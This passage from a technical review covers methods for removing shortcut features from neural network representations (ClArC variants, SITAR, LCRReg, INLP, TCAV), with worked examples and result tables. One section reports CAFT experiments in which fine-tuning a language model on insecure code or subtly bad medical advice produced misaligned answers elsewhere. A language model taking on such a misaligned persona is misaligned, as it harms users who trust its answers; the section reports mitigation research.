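to the score for "benign". This is a steep step at t = 5. Clean photographs at t = 3 and photographs with band-aids at t = 7 both lie on flat parts of the curve, where the slope is about 0.0000001. The penalty is practically zero, but moving from 3 to 7 raises the score by 6. Biased training data even encourage such a step, because it lets the head keep using the shortcut. To detect it, one can move the activations of test images the whole distance along h and record how the output changes.

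Random noise can also reveal the step, because it tests the head away from the training images. For small amounts of noise, this is almost the same as penalising the slope. Let ε be random with mean zero and variance σ², and write d for the slope of g along h and c for its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. To second order,

g(a + εh) ≈ g(a) + εd + ½ε²c.

Subtract the target y, square the result and average over ε. The terms with a single ε average to zero, ε² averages to σ², and higher powers are negligible. This gives

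E[(g(a + εh) − y)²] ≈ (g(a) − y)² + σ²d² + σ²(g(a) − y)c.

The middle term is the RR-ClArC penalty with λ = σ². The last term is zero if the head is linear, and small wherever the prediction is close to the target. Training with small noise along h therefore makes the head less sensitive to changes along h without an explicit gradient penalty.

This formula doesn't account for all the effects of larger noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 moves a photograph from t = 3 past the step at 5 about 16% of the time, so the loss includes errors that can't be predicted from the slope at 3.

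### Adding noise along axes that predict the label

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, use noise when nobody has labelled the shortcut. Their method, SITAR, assumes that the shortcut predicts the label better than any single legitimate feature does. It starts with a variational autoencoder trained to keep its latent numbers as independent of one another as possible, so that colour, for example, ends up in one number and shape in others. Each number zⱼ then gets noise in proportion to vⱼ, the absolute correlation between its mean value and the label:

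z̄ⱼ = zⱼ + αvⱼeⱼ,

where eⱼ is standard normal noise and α sets the overall strength. Besides the autoencoder's own loss, training minimises the classification loss on the noisy z̄ plus λ‖f(z) − f(z̄)‖², which penalises any difference between the outputs f with and without noise.

By the same argument as before, the slope penalty on each axis is proportional to α²vⱼ². An axis with a correlation of 0.72 gets about fifty times the penalty of an axis with a correlation of 0.1.

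SITAR uses cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, instead of squared error. For a yes/no classifier with one score and a predicted probability p, the noise therefore adds ½p(1 − p) times the squared slope, rather than the full squared slope. At p = 0.9 this factor is only 0.045, so noise alone barely penalises the slope when predictions are confident. The term that compares the outputs isn't multiplied by this factor, which probably explains why SITAR did no better than ordinary training when Pal and colleagues left that term out.

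SITAR was tested on coloured digits like those in the Chroma-VAE experiment, where shape alone gives at most 75% accuracy. The axis for colour had a correlation of 0.72 with the label, while axes that changed the digit's shape had low correlations. When colour matched the label in every training image, an ordinary classifier scored 0% on test images with the opposite colours, while SITAR scored 70.3%. Adding equal noise to all axes did not help. SITAR also failed when the autoencoder did not separate colour from shape.

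Like Chroma-VAE, SITAR can suppress a legitimate feature if it correlates strongly with the label. SITAR seems to preserve shape because shape is spread over several axes, each of which predicts little by itself, and the classifier can combine them. Pal and colleagues add that the method makes the classifier less sensitive to an axis without deleting it. When colour was uninformative in training, SITAR scored 68.8% on images like the training data, a moderate drop from 74.4% for ordinary training. SITAR might suppress a single strong medical sign, such as an irregular border, more than it suppresses shape.

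In a harder test on photographs, Pal and colleagues removed every training image in which the shortcut and the label did not match. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Task and shortcut | Ordinary training | Chroma-VAE | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair, gender | 27.5% | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| CelebA, attractiveness, smiling | 15.3% | 53.1% | 61.0% |
| Waterbirds, bird type, background | 23.9% | 11.2% | 31.0% |

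In the first task, every training image shows either a blond woman or a man who is not blond. A task of recognising gender, with hair colour as the shortcut, would have the same images and labels, so SITAR would train the same classifier for both.

SITAR did much better on Waterbirds when it started from a pretrained ResNet50 and the training data included some birds on the unusual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 86.7% for JTT, which trains a second time with more weight on the images the first network misclassified. Pal and colleagues chose models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires shortcut labels even though SITAR's training does not. On tissue slides from two unseen hospitals, SITAR scored 83.3% and ordinary training 81.6%, a difference smaller than SITAR's variation between runs.

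SITAR also trains its encoder and classifier together, so the axes can change during training. It therefore recomputes the correlations for every batch of images, whereas RR-ClArC freezes the layers and keeps h fixed.

### Removing directions while a language model learns

Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) for language models in 2025. As Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe it, CAFT first identifies directions for an unwanted concept, then projects them out of the residual stream (the activations to which each layer adds its output) during fine-tuning. While the projection is active, writing the concept into those directions doesn't reduce the training loss, so fine-tuning is less likely to strengthen it. Unlike P-ClArC, CAFT needs the projection only during training.

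One version of CAFT takes its candidate directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. The other takes them from a sparse autoencoder. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues list results for both on a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write insecure code. The task score is the share of the model's code on held-out prompts that is vulnerable.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Task score |
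|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |

Both versions reduced misalignment but made performance on the task somewhat worse. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because the pretrained model needs the deleted directions for legitimate purposes.

They also compared deleting a direction during fine-tuning with deleting it afterwards, every time the model is used. For this they built a variant of CAFT that takes its directions from an earlier fine-tuning update. The medical data consisted of subtly bad advice. They wanted the model to adopt that style only for medical questions, so the task score measures how well its medical answers match the style.

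| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Deleted during fine-tuning | Deleted at every use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical data: misaligned answers elsewhere | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Medical data: task score out of 5 | 2.28 | 2.85 | 1.18 |
| Financial posts: probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.473 | 0.459 | 0.416 |
| Financial posts: task score out of 5 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Deleting the direction every time the model is used suppressed the unwanted behaviour more than deleting it during training, as one would expect, since the model can't adapt to the deletion. But on the medical data it cut the task score almost in half, and the model refused to answer 65 of the 800 general questions. Deleting the direction during training preserved or improved the task score.

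One reason may be that the earlier layers are not frozen in these experiments. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked gradient updates along a direction computed from labelled answers, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6% after one pass through the insecure code to 3.3% after two. They attribute the rise to the model finding new directions for the same persona.

### Training towards wanted features

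Knowing what the network should use can replace knowing what it should ignore. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, compute CAVs for medically relevant concepts and train the network to keep its activations close to the subspace they span. If Pa is the projection of the activations a onto that subspace, their method, LCRReg, adds a multiple of

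1 − (a · Pa) / (‖a‖ ‖Pa‖) = 1 − ‖Pa‖ / ‖a‖

to the classification loss. The two sides are equal because a · Pa = ‖Pa‖² for an orthogonal projection.

Suppose the third activation in the mole example measures the lesion's border, and the border is the only wanted concept. The clean photograph at (2, 1, 3) then has a penalty of 0.20, and the same photograph with a band-aid, at (5, 5, 3), has a penalty of 0.61. The method discourages the band-aid's effect without anyone identifying band-aids as a problem. It also discourages any useful feature that is missing from the list of wanted concepts.

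Corbetta and colleagues tested this on photographs of the retina, where the task was to detect damage from diabetes. They wanted the model to rely on microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. To compute the CAV for this concept, they pasted either patches with microaneurysms or healthy patches into healthy images and compared the two groups. Experts had to annotate only a small separate dataset for this.

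LCRReg changes the feature extractor during training, so its CAVs could become outdated. However, updating them made training unstable, and computing them once at the start worked better. A fixed direction may be less of a problem here than in RR-ClArC because LCRReg trains the activations to move towards it, whereas in RR-ClArC the shortcut can shift to another direction that the fixed penalty doesn't cover.

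Corbetta and colleagues added artificial markers that predicted the diagnosis, then swapped them between classes in the test images. LCRReg made a ResNet50 substantially more robust to this swap. SVM filter CAVs worked best in this test, although pattern CAVs work better for RR-ClArC. Corbetta and colleagues suspect that directions that separate the concept from everything else are a better guide for training.

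The method helped only slightly with natural differences between datasets. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes, rose from 57.2% to 58.3% across five unseen collections, but fell from 96.8% to 94.7% on images like the training data. The method had almost no effect on the much deeper ResNet152.

Choosing the settings was also difficult. When Corbetta and colleagues tuned LCRReg on validation images with the same markers as the training images, the search tended to select settings that let the network use the markers, and robustness barely improved. They had to take the settings from an experiment with artificial shapes, in which the test images did not contain the shortcut.

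## When the shortcut direction overlaps with features the task needs

Correcting for a shortcut direction does harm if that direction also carries features the task needs. This overlap may exist only in the estimated direction, because the images with the shortcut also differ from the others in their diagnosis. It may also exist in the network itself, if adding the shortcut to an image moves the activations partly along a direction the task uses. Papers call both problems "entanglement", but they need different remedies, because better samples can correct the estimate but can't remove an overlap in the trained network.

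### How the label gets into the estimate

Suppose that 98% of benign lesions and 2% of malignant ones have a patch beside them, and that the two classes are the same size. Delzer and Bender built several of their test datasets with these proportions. Let a patch shift the activations by h and let being benign shift them by u, where h and u are perpendicular unit vectors. The two directions then don't overlap in the network itself.

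A pattern CAV computed from all the images compares those with a patch to those without. Of the images with a patch, 98% are benign, compared with 2% of the others. The difference of means is therefore

h + (0.98 − 0.02)u = h + 0.96u.

Any other feature enters the estimate in the same way, multiplied by the difference in how often it occurs in the two groups. Here the estimate is about 44 degrees from the patch direction h. Projecting out the estimate leaves 69% of the length of h and 72% of the length of the diagnosis direction u, so the correction removes almost as much of the diagnosis as of the patch.

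Those percentages understate the damage. A projection P that removes h + 0.96u maps it to zero, which means that

Ph = −0.96Pu.

After the projection, any linear head's response to a patch is therefore −0.96 times its response to the diagnosis. The correction can make a sound classifier depend on the shortcut. For a head with weights u, the response to a patch changes from 0 to −0.50, and the response to the diagnosis falls from 1 to 0.52.

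Retraining the head doesn't help much. If malignant lesions without a patch lie at 0 and benign lesions without a patch lie at 1, then benign lesions with a patch lie at 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. The two most common kinds of image, malignant without a patch and benign with one, are therefore almost in the same place, and a little noise makes them impossible to tell apart.

Computing the CAV within one class avoids this, because the difference of means is then h on average, but finding enough images is difficult. Delzer and Bender had 800 training images per dataset, so with these proportions each class contained only eight examples of its rare kind.

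Suppose the layer has 512 neurons, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. The difference between a mean of 8 images and a mean of 392 then has a random error of length 0.81, nearly as long as h itself. This estimate is typically 39 degrees away from h, hardly closer than the contaminated estimate from both classes, which is 44 degrees away. But a random direction in 512 dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to u, so projecting out the noisy estimate would leave over 99% of the diagnosis, along with about 63% of the patch's shift. The correction is weak but fairly harmless, and more images would improve it. The estimate from both classes would still settle at h + 0.96u, however many images were added.

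How much this matters depends on the dataset. In a second version of their datasets, Delzer and Bender added the shortcut to half of one class, so that class has 200 training images with the shortcut and 200 without it. The ISIC archive also makes it easy to compare images within a class, since nearly half of its benign images have a patch. If every benign lesion had a patch and no malignant one did, neither class would contain both kinds of image, and one would have to paste patches into images to make pairs.

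### Why a perfect probe can still use the task features

A filter CAV seems to escape this problem. If h alone reveals whether an image has a patch, a classifier trained to detect patches gains no accuracy by using u. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that it may use u anyway. Their premises mostly favour the probe:

- The task features and the shortcut's features occupy separate coordinates of the activations.
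- The shortcut's features separate the images with the shortcut from those without it perfectly.
- Among the images closest to the boundary of a probe that uses only the shortcut's features, the task features also reveal whether the shortcut is present.
- Training maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest image. A support vector machine does this on separable data, and logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough.

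The trained probe therefore gives some weight to the task features. If a probe uses only the shortcut's features, adding a small weight on the task features can, by the third premise, move all the closest images further from the boundary. The other images were already further away, and a small enough weight keeps them beyond the old margin, so the margin grows. This means the original probe didn't have the largest possible margin.

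For example, let the first coordinate be the task feature and the second the shortcut. Most images lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a few exceptions lie at (−1, 2) and (1, −2). The sign of the second coordinate identifies the shortcut in every image. A probe with weights (0, 1) has a margin of 1. With weights (0.5, 1), every image gets a score of 1.5 or −1.5, and dividing by the length of the weights gives a margin of 1.34. Training favors these weights, which are about 27 degrees from the shortcut's direction.

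The third premise is the questionable one. If one exception moves from (−1, 2) to (−1, 1), it becomes one of the images closest to the boundary. Any weight on the task feature would now bring it closer, so the best probe is (0, 1) again. Kumar and colleagues prove that when the shortcut has only one feature, their conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. A large dataset with many exceptions may therefore produce a clean probe, but with eight exceptions, one is much less likely to lie in the right place.

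INLP repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its weights, so this error damages the representation. In the example, a head with weights (1, 0) uses only the task feature. Projecting out (0.5, 1) changes its effective weights to (0.8, −0.4). An image at (1, 3), whose shortcut is strong, then gets a score of −0.4 instead of 1 and changes class. Later rounds can't undo this, because the projection has discarded the dimension needed to separate the two features. Kumar and colleagues also prove that further projections keep shortening the activations as long as each new probe finds a new direction, so enough rounds can reduce them to zero.

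To test this empirically, they trained text classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the shortcut, so relying on it could not improve the classifiers' predictions. They then froze the classifiers and applied INLP. A good removal method would have left the predictions unchanged.

In one task, the classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut was negation words such as "nobody". If the shortcut was correlated with the label in the data given to INLP, the classifier ended up guessing at random. On two tasks with Twitter messages, where the concepts to remove were the writer's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. Accuracy fell sooner when the concept was more strongly correlated with the label.

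Stopping INLP early, the obvious defence, can leave the classifier more reliant on the shortcut than before. Kumar and colleagues built a task of detecting number words in a sentence, with sentence length as the shortcut. When label and length agreed in 80% of examples, by the round in which accuracy first dropped, changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. Accuracy dropped even though the classifiers had not used the concept, which undermines the common practice of treating a drop after removing a concept as evidence that the network used it.

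Adversarial training, which trains the features so that a probe can't predict the shortcut from them, has a related weakness. If the label and shortcut agree in 80% of examples, features that encode only the label still predict the shortcut with 80% accuracy, so 80% probe accuracy doesn't show whether the shortcut's own features are gone. In the contradiction task, probe accuracy stopped falling at about the level of the correlation, and the classifier still depended on negation words.

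Kumar and colleagues measured that dependence with the score

|1 − A/A*|,

where A is the accuracy on examples that break the usual correlation and A* is the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples. They conjecture that every removal method based on a probe will fail in similar ways. That seems too broad if the probe's training data are well chosen. To obtain a clean probe for comparison, they trained one on examples with a single task label, which is the same precaution as computing a CAV within one class.

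### When the overlap is in the network

The label cancels in pairs of images, so pairs can be used to look for overlap in the network itself. Bareeva and colleagues computed pattern CAVs from pairs, then measured how far 500 clean images and all the images with the shortcut lay along each CAV.

In the two cases examined most closely, both in ResNet18, the clean images furthest along the CAV shared a class or a visible feature. Along the green box direction, clean birds of class 1 lay well towards the end where the images with a box were. This network had learned to predict class 1 whenever a box was present, so it may have represented the box partly with the features it used to recognise class 1 birds. Along the direction for bright reflections on skin, the clean photographs that scored highest showed pale skin or white patches of skin. The network probably uses some of the same features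 for all bright areas. Removing the direction would treat pale skin like a reflection, though paleness could matter for the diagnosis.

In another network, an EfficientNet-B0 trained on ten classes of birds, Bareeva and colleagues compared the directions of ten background objects with the average feature direction of each class. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.80 to 0.90. All ten objects appeared only beside birds of class 0, but their directions were also strongly aligned with those of other classes. Subtracting them could therefore change the predicted class for birds of almost any class.

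P-ClArC, which moves every image to the average clean level along the shortcut direction, did this kind of damage. In ResNet18, it cut accuracy on clean birds from 98.8% to 40.1% when it removed the green box, and from 93.3% to 3.6% when it removed ten objects at once. Both times, the accuracy and F1 score, which combines precision and recall, match those of a network that predicts class 0 for every image. The clean examples used to compute the correction were all birds of class 0, so P-ClArC may have moved every bird to the level of that class. This can't fully explain the results, because the VGG16 corrected for the green box seems to have predicted class 1 every time.

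When the shortcut and task directions overlap in the network, removing the shortcut need not ruin the predictions if the head can adapt. Suppose the shortcut's direction h is known exactly and has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the task direction u. Projecting out h removes the shortcut completely and leaves 87% of the length of u. For a head with weights u, the response to the task falls from 1 to 0.75. A retrained head can restore the response with larger weights, but this increases the noise in the score by about 15%. At a similarity of 0.98, restoring it would multiply the noise by five.

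After the correct shortcut direction is projected out, a head can still recover whatever part of the task feature is not parallel to the shortcut. A contaminated estimate is worse because it can leave the shortcut and the task feature mixed. In the example with h + 0.96u, the patch and the diagnosis lay along the same direction after the projection, so no later weights could separate them.

### Correcting only the images that need it

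If retraining takes too many resources, one can at least avoid correcting clean images. Bareeva and colleagues call this reactive correction, and R-ClArC is their reactive version of P-ClArC. The network first processes an image x as usual, and a rule r(x) then returns the set of shortcuts to correct. If the set is empty, the original prediction stands. Otherwise, P-ClArC removes only those shortcuts' directions, and the network runs the head again.

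They tested two rules and their combination:

- The class rule corrects for a shortcut if the network predicts a class associated with it. For example, it removes the band-aid direction only if the network has classified a lesion as a common mole.
- The detection rule corrects for a shortcut if a separate linear classifier finds it in the activations.
- The combined rule requires both conditions.

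The correction can be applied only when the network predicts a particular class. This suits the most dangerous mistake, which is classifying a cancer as benign because of a band-aid. It also handles features that are shortcuts for one class and evidence for another. For example, in a network that recognises horses by hurdles, the direction for hurdles may overlap with that for stripes. Correcting only "horse" predictions leaves the stripe features intact when the network predicts "zebra". RR-ClArC can similarly limit its correction by penalising only one class's response to the shortcut direction.

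Bareeva and colleagues give a three-dimensional example in which a rule prevents shortcut removal from reducing accuracy. Clean points of class 1 are centred on (0, 8, 0) and points of class 2 on (6, 1, 1). Two shortcuts move class 1 points to around (1, 8, 8) and (1, 1, 8). The second shortcut lowers the middle coordinate, which also distinguishes the classes. Removing both directions moves the centre of class 2 to about (5.8, 8, −0.7), so only the first coordinate still separates it clearly from class 1. The trained network then misclassified many class 2 points. Both rules left most of these points unchanged and preserved accuracy.

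The table gives the percentage accuracy of real networks on clean images, then on images with the shortcut. For the skin photographs, the first number is the accuracy on clean images after correction for band-aids, skin markers and reflections, and the second is the accuracy on images with a pasted reflection.

| Network and shortcut | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, class rule | R-ClArC, detection rule | R-ClArC, both rules |
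|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, green box | 98.8 / 12.1 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 |
| VGG16, green box | 98.8 / 27.3 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 95.2 / 3.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, green box | 99.4 / 6.1 | 91.6 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 99.4 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 |
| ResNet18, ten objects | 93.3 / 100.0 | 3.6 / 100.0 | 93.3 / 100.0 | 92.6 / 100.0 | 93.3 / 100.0 |
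| VGG16, ten objects | 91.8 / 97.0 | 4.6 / 100.0 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 87.6 / 100.0 | 91.8 / 97.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ten objects | 86.6 / 97.0 | 10.7 / 0.0 | 83.4 / 0.0 | 82.9 / 1.5 | 83.4 / 1.5 |
| ResNet18, skin | 83.3 / 50.1 | 61.0 / 45.1 | 83.3 / 59.5 | 83.0 / 46.2 | 83.0 / 50.3 |
| VGG16, skin | 79.5 / 20.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 79.2 / 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, skin | 85.3 / 57.9 | 51.5 / 51.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 | 83.5 / 59.8 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

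The clear success is the green box in ResNet18, where the detection rule raised accuracy on birds with a box from 12.1% to 97.0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.2 points. Judging by the percentages, the test set probably had only about 33 birds with a box, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

Recovered clean accuracy is weaker evidence of a useful correction in the other networks. With the class rule, VGG16's scores for the green box were exactly the same as without correction. The rule applies the correction when the network predicts class 1, but the corrected VGG16 apparently predicts class 1 for every image, so the correction leaves those predictions unchanged. The share of the heatmap on the box still fell from 22.7% to 11.3%, so the heatmaps alone would have suggested that the correction was useful.

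A similar accident probably explains the full recovery in ResNet18 with ten objects. The rule applies when that network predicts class 0, and the network still predicts class 0 after correction. In EfficientNet-B0, however, the same rule stops the network from recognising class 0, so accuracy on the birds with objects, which all belong to that class, falls from 97.0% to zero.

The skin photographs are a better test of what a rule can do. P-ClArC reduced accuracy on clean photographs by 16 to 34 points, while R-ClArC with both rules reduced it by less than one point. With the class rule alone, accuracy on photographs with a pasted reflection rose by 9.4 points in ResNet18 and 7.8 in EfficientNet-B0, though EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean photographs fell by 6.7 points.

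In VGG16, P-ClArC was more accurate than any version of R-ClArC on images with pasted reflections, at 56.8% against at most 47.7%. Every image in this test contained the shortcut, so it was right to correct them all. The detection rule reached only 27.6%, probably because its classifier, which was trained on natural reflections, missed many pasted ones, though the classifier was correct on 93.4% of held-out examples. But P-ClArC had a lower F1 score than the class rule, at 24.3 against 32.1, which suggests that it gained accuracy mainly on the common diagnoses.

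Bareeva and colleagues also suggest correcting only when heatmaps show that the shortcut affected the prediction, or when an expert asks for it. No rule protects the useful features of an image that does contain the shortcut. If an image shows a cancer beside a band-aid, it gets the full correction, which also affects any signs of cancer that overlap with the band-aid's direction.

### Estimating several directions together

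*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) tries to find a better shortcut direction by estimating it together with a direction for the task. It assumes that the two are at right angles. This assumption concerns only the directions, so the shortcut and task features may still be correlated in the data.

The example with points at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 2) and (1, −2) shows why this could help. When fitted on its own, the shortcut probe tilted to (0.5, 1) to gain a larger margin. If the task probe must stay at right angles to it, the task probe tilts from (1, 0) to (1, −0.5). Its score for the common image at (1, 1) then falls from 1 to 0.5, and its margin from 1 to 0.45. The joint fit therefore discourages contamination, because putting weight on the task feature in the shortcut probe makes the task probe worse.

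Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, extend this idea to many concepts. In photographs of celebrities, beards and neckties often occur together, so CAVs computed separately for the two point in similar directions. The method adjusts all the CAVs at once to minimise

L + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

where L is the usual loss for pattern CAVs, C is a matrix with one unit-length CAV per row, and I is the identity matrix. The entries of CCᵀ are the cosine similarities between CAVs, and the penalty is the sum of their squared differences from I. It is zero when all the CAVs are at right angles. A larger weight on chosen pairs can concentrate the effort on the concepts that overlap most.

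With α between about 0.0001 and 1, the 40 CAVs for CelebA in VGG16 became almost exactly perpendicular to one another while still detecting their concepts well. Detection improved most for "pale skin" and deteriorated most for "young". Much larger values of α made the CAVs perpendicular but nearly useless.

Erogullari and colleagues then tested the new directions with P-ClArC. They put a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the photographs with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. As in the 98% example, the ordinary CAV for the timestamp should contain 0.4 times the shift caused by the box, plus a component for blond hair. Removing this CAV from VGG16 slightly raised accuracy on photographs with a timestamp but substantially reduced it on clean ones. Removing the perpendicular CAV instead gave good accuracy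 on both.

This supports the idea that contaminated estimates caused much of the damage in that experiment. It is weaker evidence about overlap in the network itself. Suppose that a timestamp moves the activations partly along u, with a cosine similarity of 0.5. If its CAV is forced to be at right angles to u, projecting out that CAV leaves u intact, but it also leaves half the length of the timestamp's shift. That half lies along u, where an existing head is likely to use it. Whether two directions are at right angles also depends on how each neuron is scaled.

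Erogullari and colleagues judge whether a CAV still has the right direction by how well it detects its concept, but the skin-marker example showed that a CAV can detect its concept well and still point in the wrong direction. Pairs of images would test the direction more directly. The method also needs labels for the concepts it is supposed to protect, so it does not protect useful features that have no label.

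### When the choice of projection stops mattering

If the task label is known, one can also leave the contaminated direction as it is and change how much the correction subtracts. Linear erasure has to remove d, the mean difference between images with and without the shortcut. Let k be the mean difference between the two classes. Unless d and k are parallel, one can choose a vector r with r · d = 1 and r · k = 0 and replace the activations a with

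a − d(r · a).

This maps d to zero but leaves k, the average difference between the classes, unchanged. LEACE instead uses the r that changes the activations least, and orthogonal projection uses a multiple of d for r.

Protecting k can greatly distort some images. In the 98% example, d = h + 0.96u and k = u + 0.96h are almost parallel, so the required r is large, about 12.8h − 12.2u. The edit preserves the average by exaggerating the rare images. For example, a benign lesion without a patch moves from a distance of 1 to about 18 from the starting point, and noise grows along with it.

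If one retrains a linear head afterwards, the choice of r may make no difference at all. Let P₁ and P₂ be two projections that remove the same direction d. P₁ changes a only by a multiple of d, and P₂ deletes any multiple of d, so

P₂P₁a = P₂a.

A head with weights w after P₂ therefore gives the same scores as a head with weights P₂ᵀw after P₁. The same holds with P₁ and P₂ swapped, so every linear classifier available after one projection is also available after the other. If training finds the best-fitting classifier without restricting the weights, both projections lead to the same predictions.

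The choice between the two projections matters when the head stays frozen, because its weights can't compensate. It also matters when training penalises large weights or stops early, since one projection may require much larger weights than the other for the same classifier. The choice of d matters even if the head is retrained, because projections that remove different directions discard different information, which no head can recover.

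### The angle between two probes as a warning sign

Knowing in advance whether a shortcut overlaps with the task would be useful. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trains one linear probe for the task label and another for the shortcut, then takes the absolute cosine similarity between their weights. A high value is supposed to indicate that the shortcut affects the model's decisions, even when the shortcut probe is equally accurate in cases where the shortcut is harmless.

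Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to classify the sentiment of short texts. In one experiment, negative texts were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, a prefix naming "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" revealed the answer. When 99% of the training texts contained the capitals shortcut, accuracy on clean texts fell from 93.2% to 49.0% for Llama and from 91.8% to 60.2% for Gemma. With speaker prefixes at the same rate, Gemma's accuracy was still 84.2%. In a related comparison with more training data, the final cosines were 0.28 and 0.23 for capitals and below 0.01 for prefixes.

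The cosine was a less reliable warning in Llama. In a third experiment, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the shortcut was the share of words that the sentences had in common. At the 99% setting, the plotted cosines in Llama's deeper layers were roughly 0.1 to 0.15 for both word overlap and speaker prefixes, but the prefix produced a 30-point gap between test texts with and without the shortcut, twice the gap for word overlap.

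Singh also trained the models with a penalty on the alignment between the two probes. In both models, reported accuracy without the shortcut rose by exactly 10.0 points for capitals and word overlap and fell by exactly 0.2 points for prefixes. These results are surprisingly regular, and the plots of repeated runs are titled "illustrative", so the gains need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

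The cosine also has a more basic limitation, because it compares two filters, and a filter's direction depends on the noise it must cancel. Suppose the shortcut shifts the activations by (1, 0) and the task feature shifts them by (0, 1), with equal noise in both neurons and a noise correlation of 0.8. The best filters are proportional to (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1). Their absolute cosine is 0.98, although the shifts are at right angles. To decide whether to remove a direction, it is better to compare the shift that the shortcut causes in pairs of images with the mean differences between clean images of different classes.

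## How the corrections are tested and how they compare

Researchers judge these corrections by accuracy, by heatmaps, and by how the output changes when the latent representation moves along the shortcut direction. These measures can give conflicting results for the same network, so the correction that looks best often depends on the measure.

### What accuracy measures

Clean accuracy shows how much a correction harms the classification of ordinary images, and biased accuracy shows how well the network classifies images when every one contains the shortcut. Neither is enough alone. A network that gives the same answer to every image can score 100% on biased images if they all belong to one class, as seems to have happened with the green box in ResNet18.

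Accuracy also changes only when the predicted class changes. Suppose a band-aid lowers the predicted probability of cancer from 0.95 to 0.55. The prediction is still correct, so accuracy stays the same, but the same band-aid could make the network miss a cancer that it would otherwise detect with less confidence.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any combination of class and shortcut, and it is used when some combinations are rare in the test set. With two classes and one shortcut, there are four such groups. Delzer and Bender also report average group accuracy, the mean over the four groups. In one of their datasets, where background brightness predicts the label, an uncorrected network classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly. Its average group accuracy was 49.7% and its worst-group accuracy was zero, but the rare groups contained too few images to lower its ordinary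 accuracy much.

Average group accuracy and worst-group accuracy can move in opposite directions. On photographs of celebrities in which gender predicts blond hair, one correction raised the average from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%. A low score in one group doesn't prove that the network relies on the shortcut, since the images in that group may be harder for other reasons.

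### Heatmaps and TCAV scores

Measuring the share of a heatmap that falls on the shortcut requires a mask of the shortcut's location, but no rare groups. This measure can't be used for shortcuts that have no location, such as the brightness of an X-ray. It can also understate an improvement. For the skin photographs with the words "Clever Hans", accuracy rose sharply but the share on the words barely changed.

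TCAV measures the response to a direction instead of a region. Let X₊ be the set of images that contain the concept, and let g be the score of one class. Then

TCAV = (number of images in X₊ with ∇g(a(x)) · h > 0) / (number of images in X₊).

As before, a score of 0.5 means that the direction has no consistent effect.

Testing a correction with TCAV can be circular. RR-ClArC trains the slopes along its CAV towards zero, so a TCAV score computed with the same CAV tends to look good whether or not the CAV matches the shortcut.

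The earlier example with two neurons shows how this can happen. The shortcut shifted the activations by (1, 0), but the filter CAV was h = (0.78, −0.62). Suppose that after the correction, the slope along h is 0.01 for half of the images and −0.01 for the other half, so TCAV with h is exactly 0.5. The correction does not change the slope along u = (0.62, 0.78), the direction at right angles to h, so that slope is still 0.62 for every image. The real shift is 0.78h + 0.62u, so the slope along it is about 0.39 for every image, and TCAV with the real shift is 1. If that slope was 1 before the correction, about 39% of the shortcut's effect remains.

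Pahde and colleagues avoid this problem by inserting the shortcut into a copy of each test image and using the change in activations, a(x̃) − a(x), in place of h. If the shortcut still raises the class score, the score's slope along this change will usually be positive, whichever direction the correction suppressed.

Even with the right direction, the TCAV score measures only the fraction of images with a positive slope, regardless of the slope's size. A slope of 0.001 on every image gives a score of 1, while slopes of 10 on half of the images and −10 on the other half give 0.5. For a linear head, every image has the same slope, so the score can only be 0 or 1. A slope of exactly zero gives a score of 0, the same as a consistently negative effect.

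Pahde and colleagues report how far TCAV was from 0.5, using the paired directions, and some of their results show how little it can reveal:

- In an uncorrected ResNet50 trained on the skin photographs with timestamps, TCAV was only 0.04 from neutral, yet adding a timestamp reduced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.51.
- In VGG16, correction with the logistic regression CAV left TCAV 0.07 from neutral, and correction with the pattern CAV left it 0.10 away. By this measure logistic regression did better, but its biased accuracy was 0.37, against 0.69 for the pattern CAV.
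- In the vision transformer, correction with the pattern CAV raised biased accuracy from 0.67 to 0.73, while TCAV stayed 0.25 from neutral.

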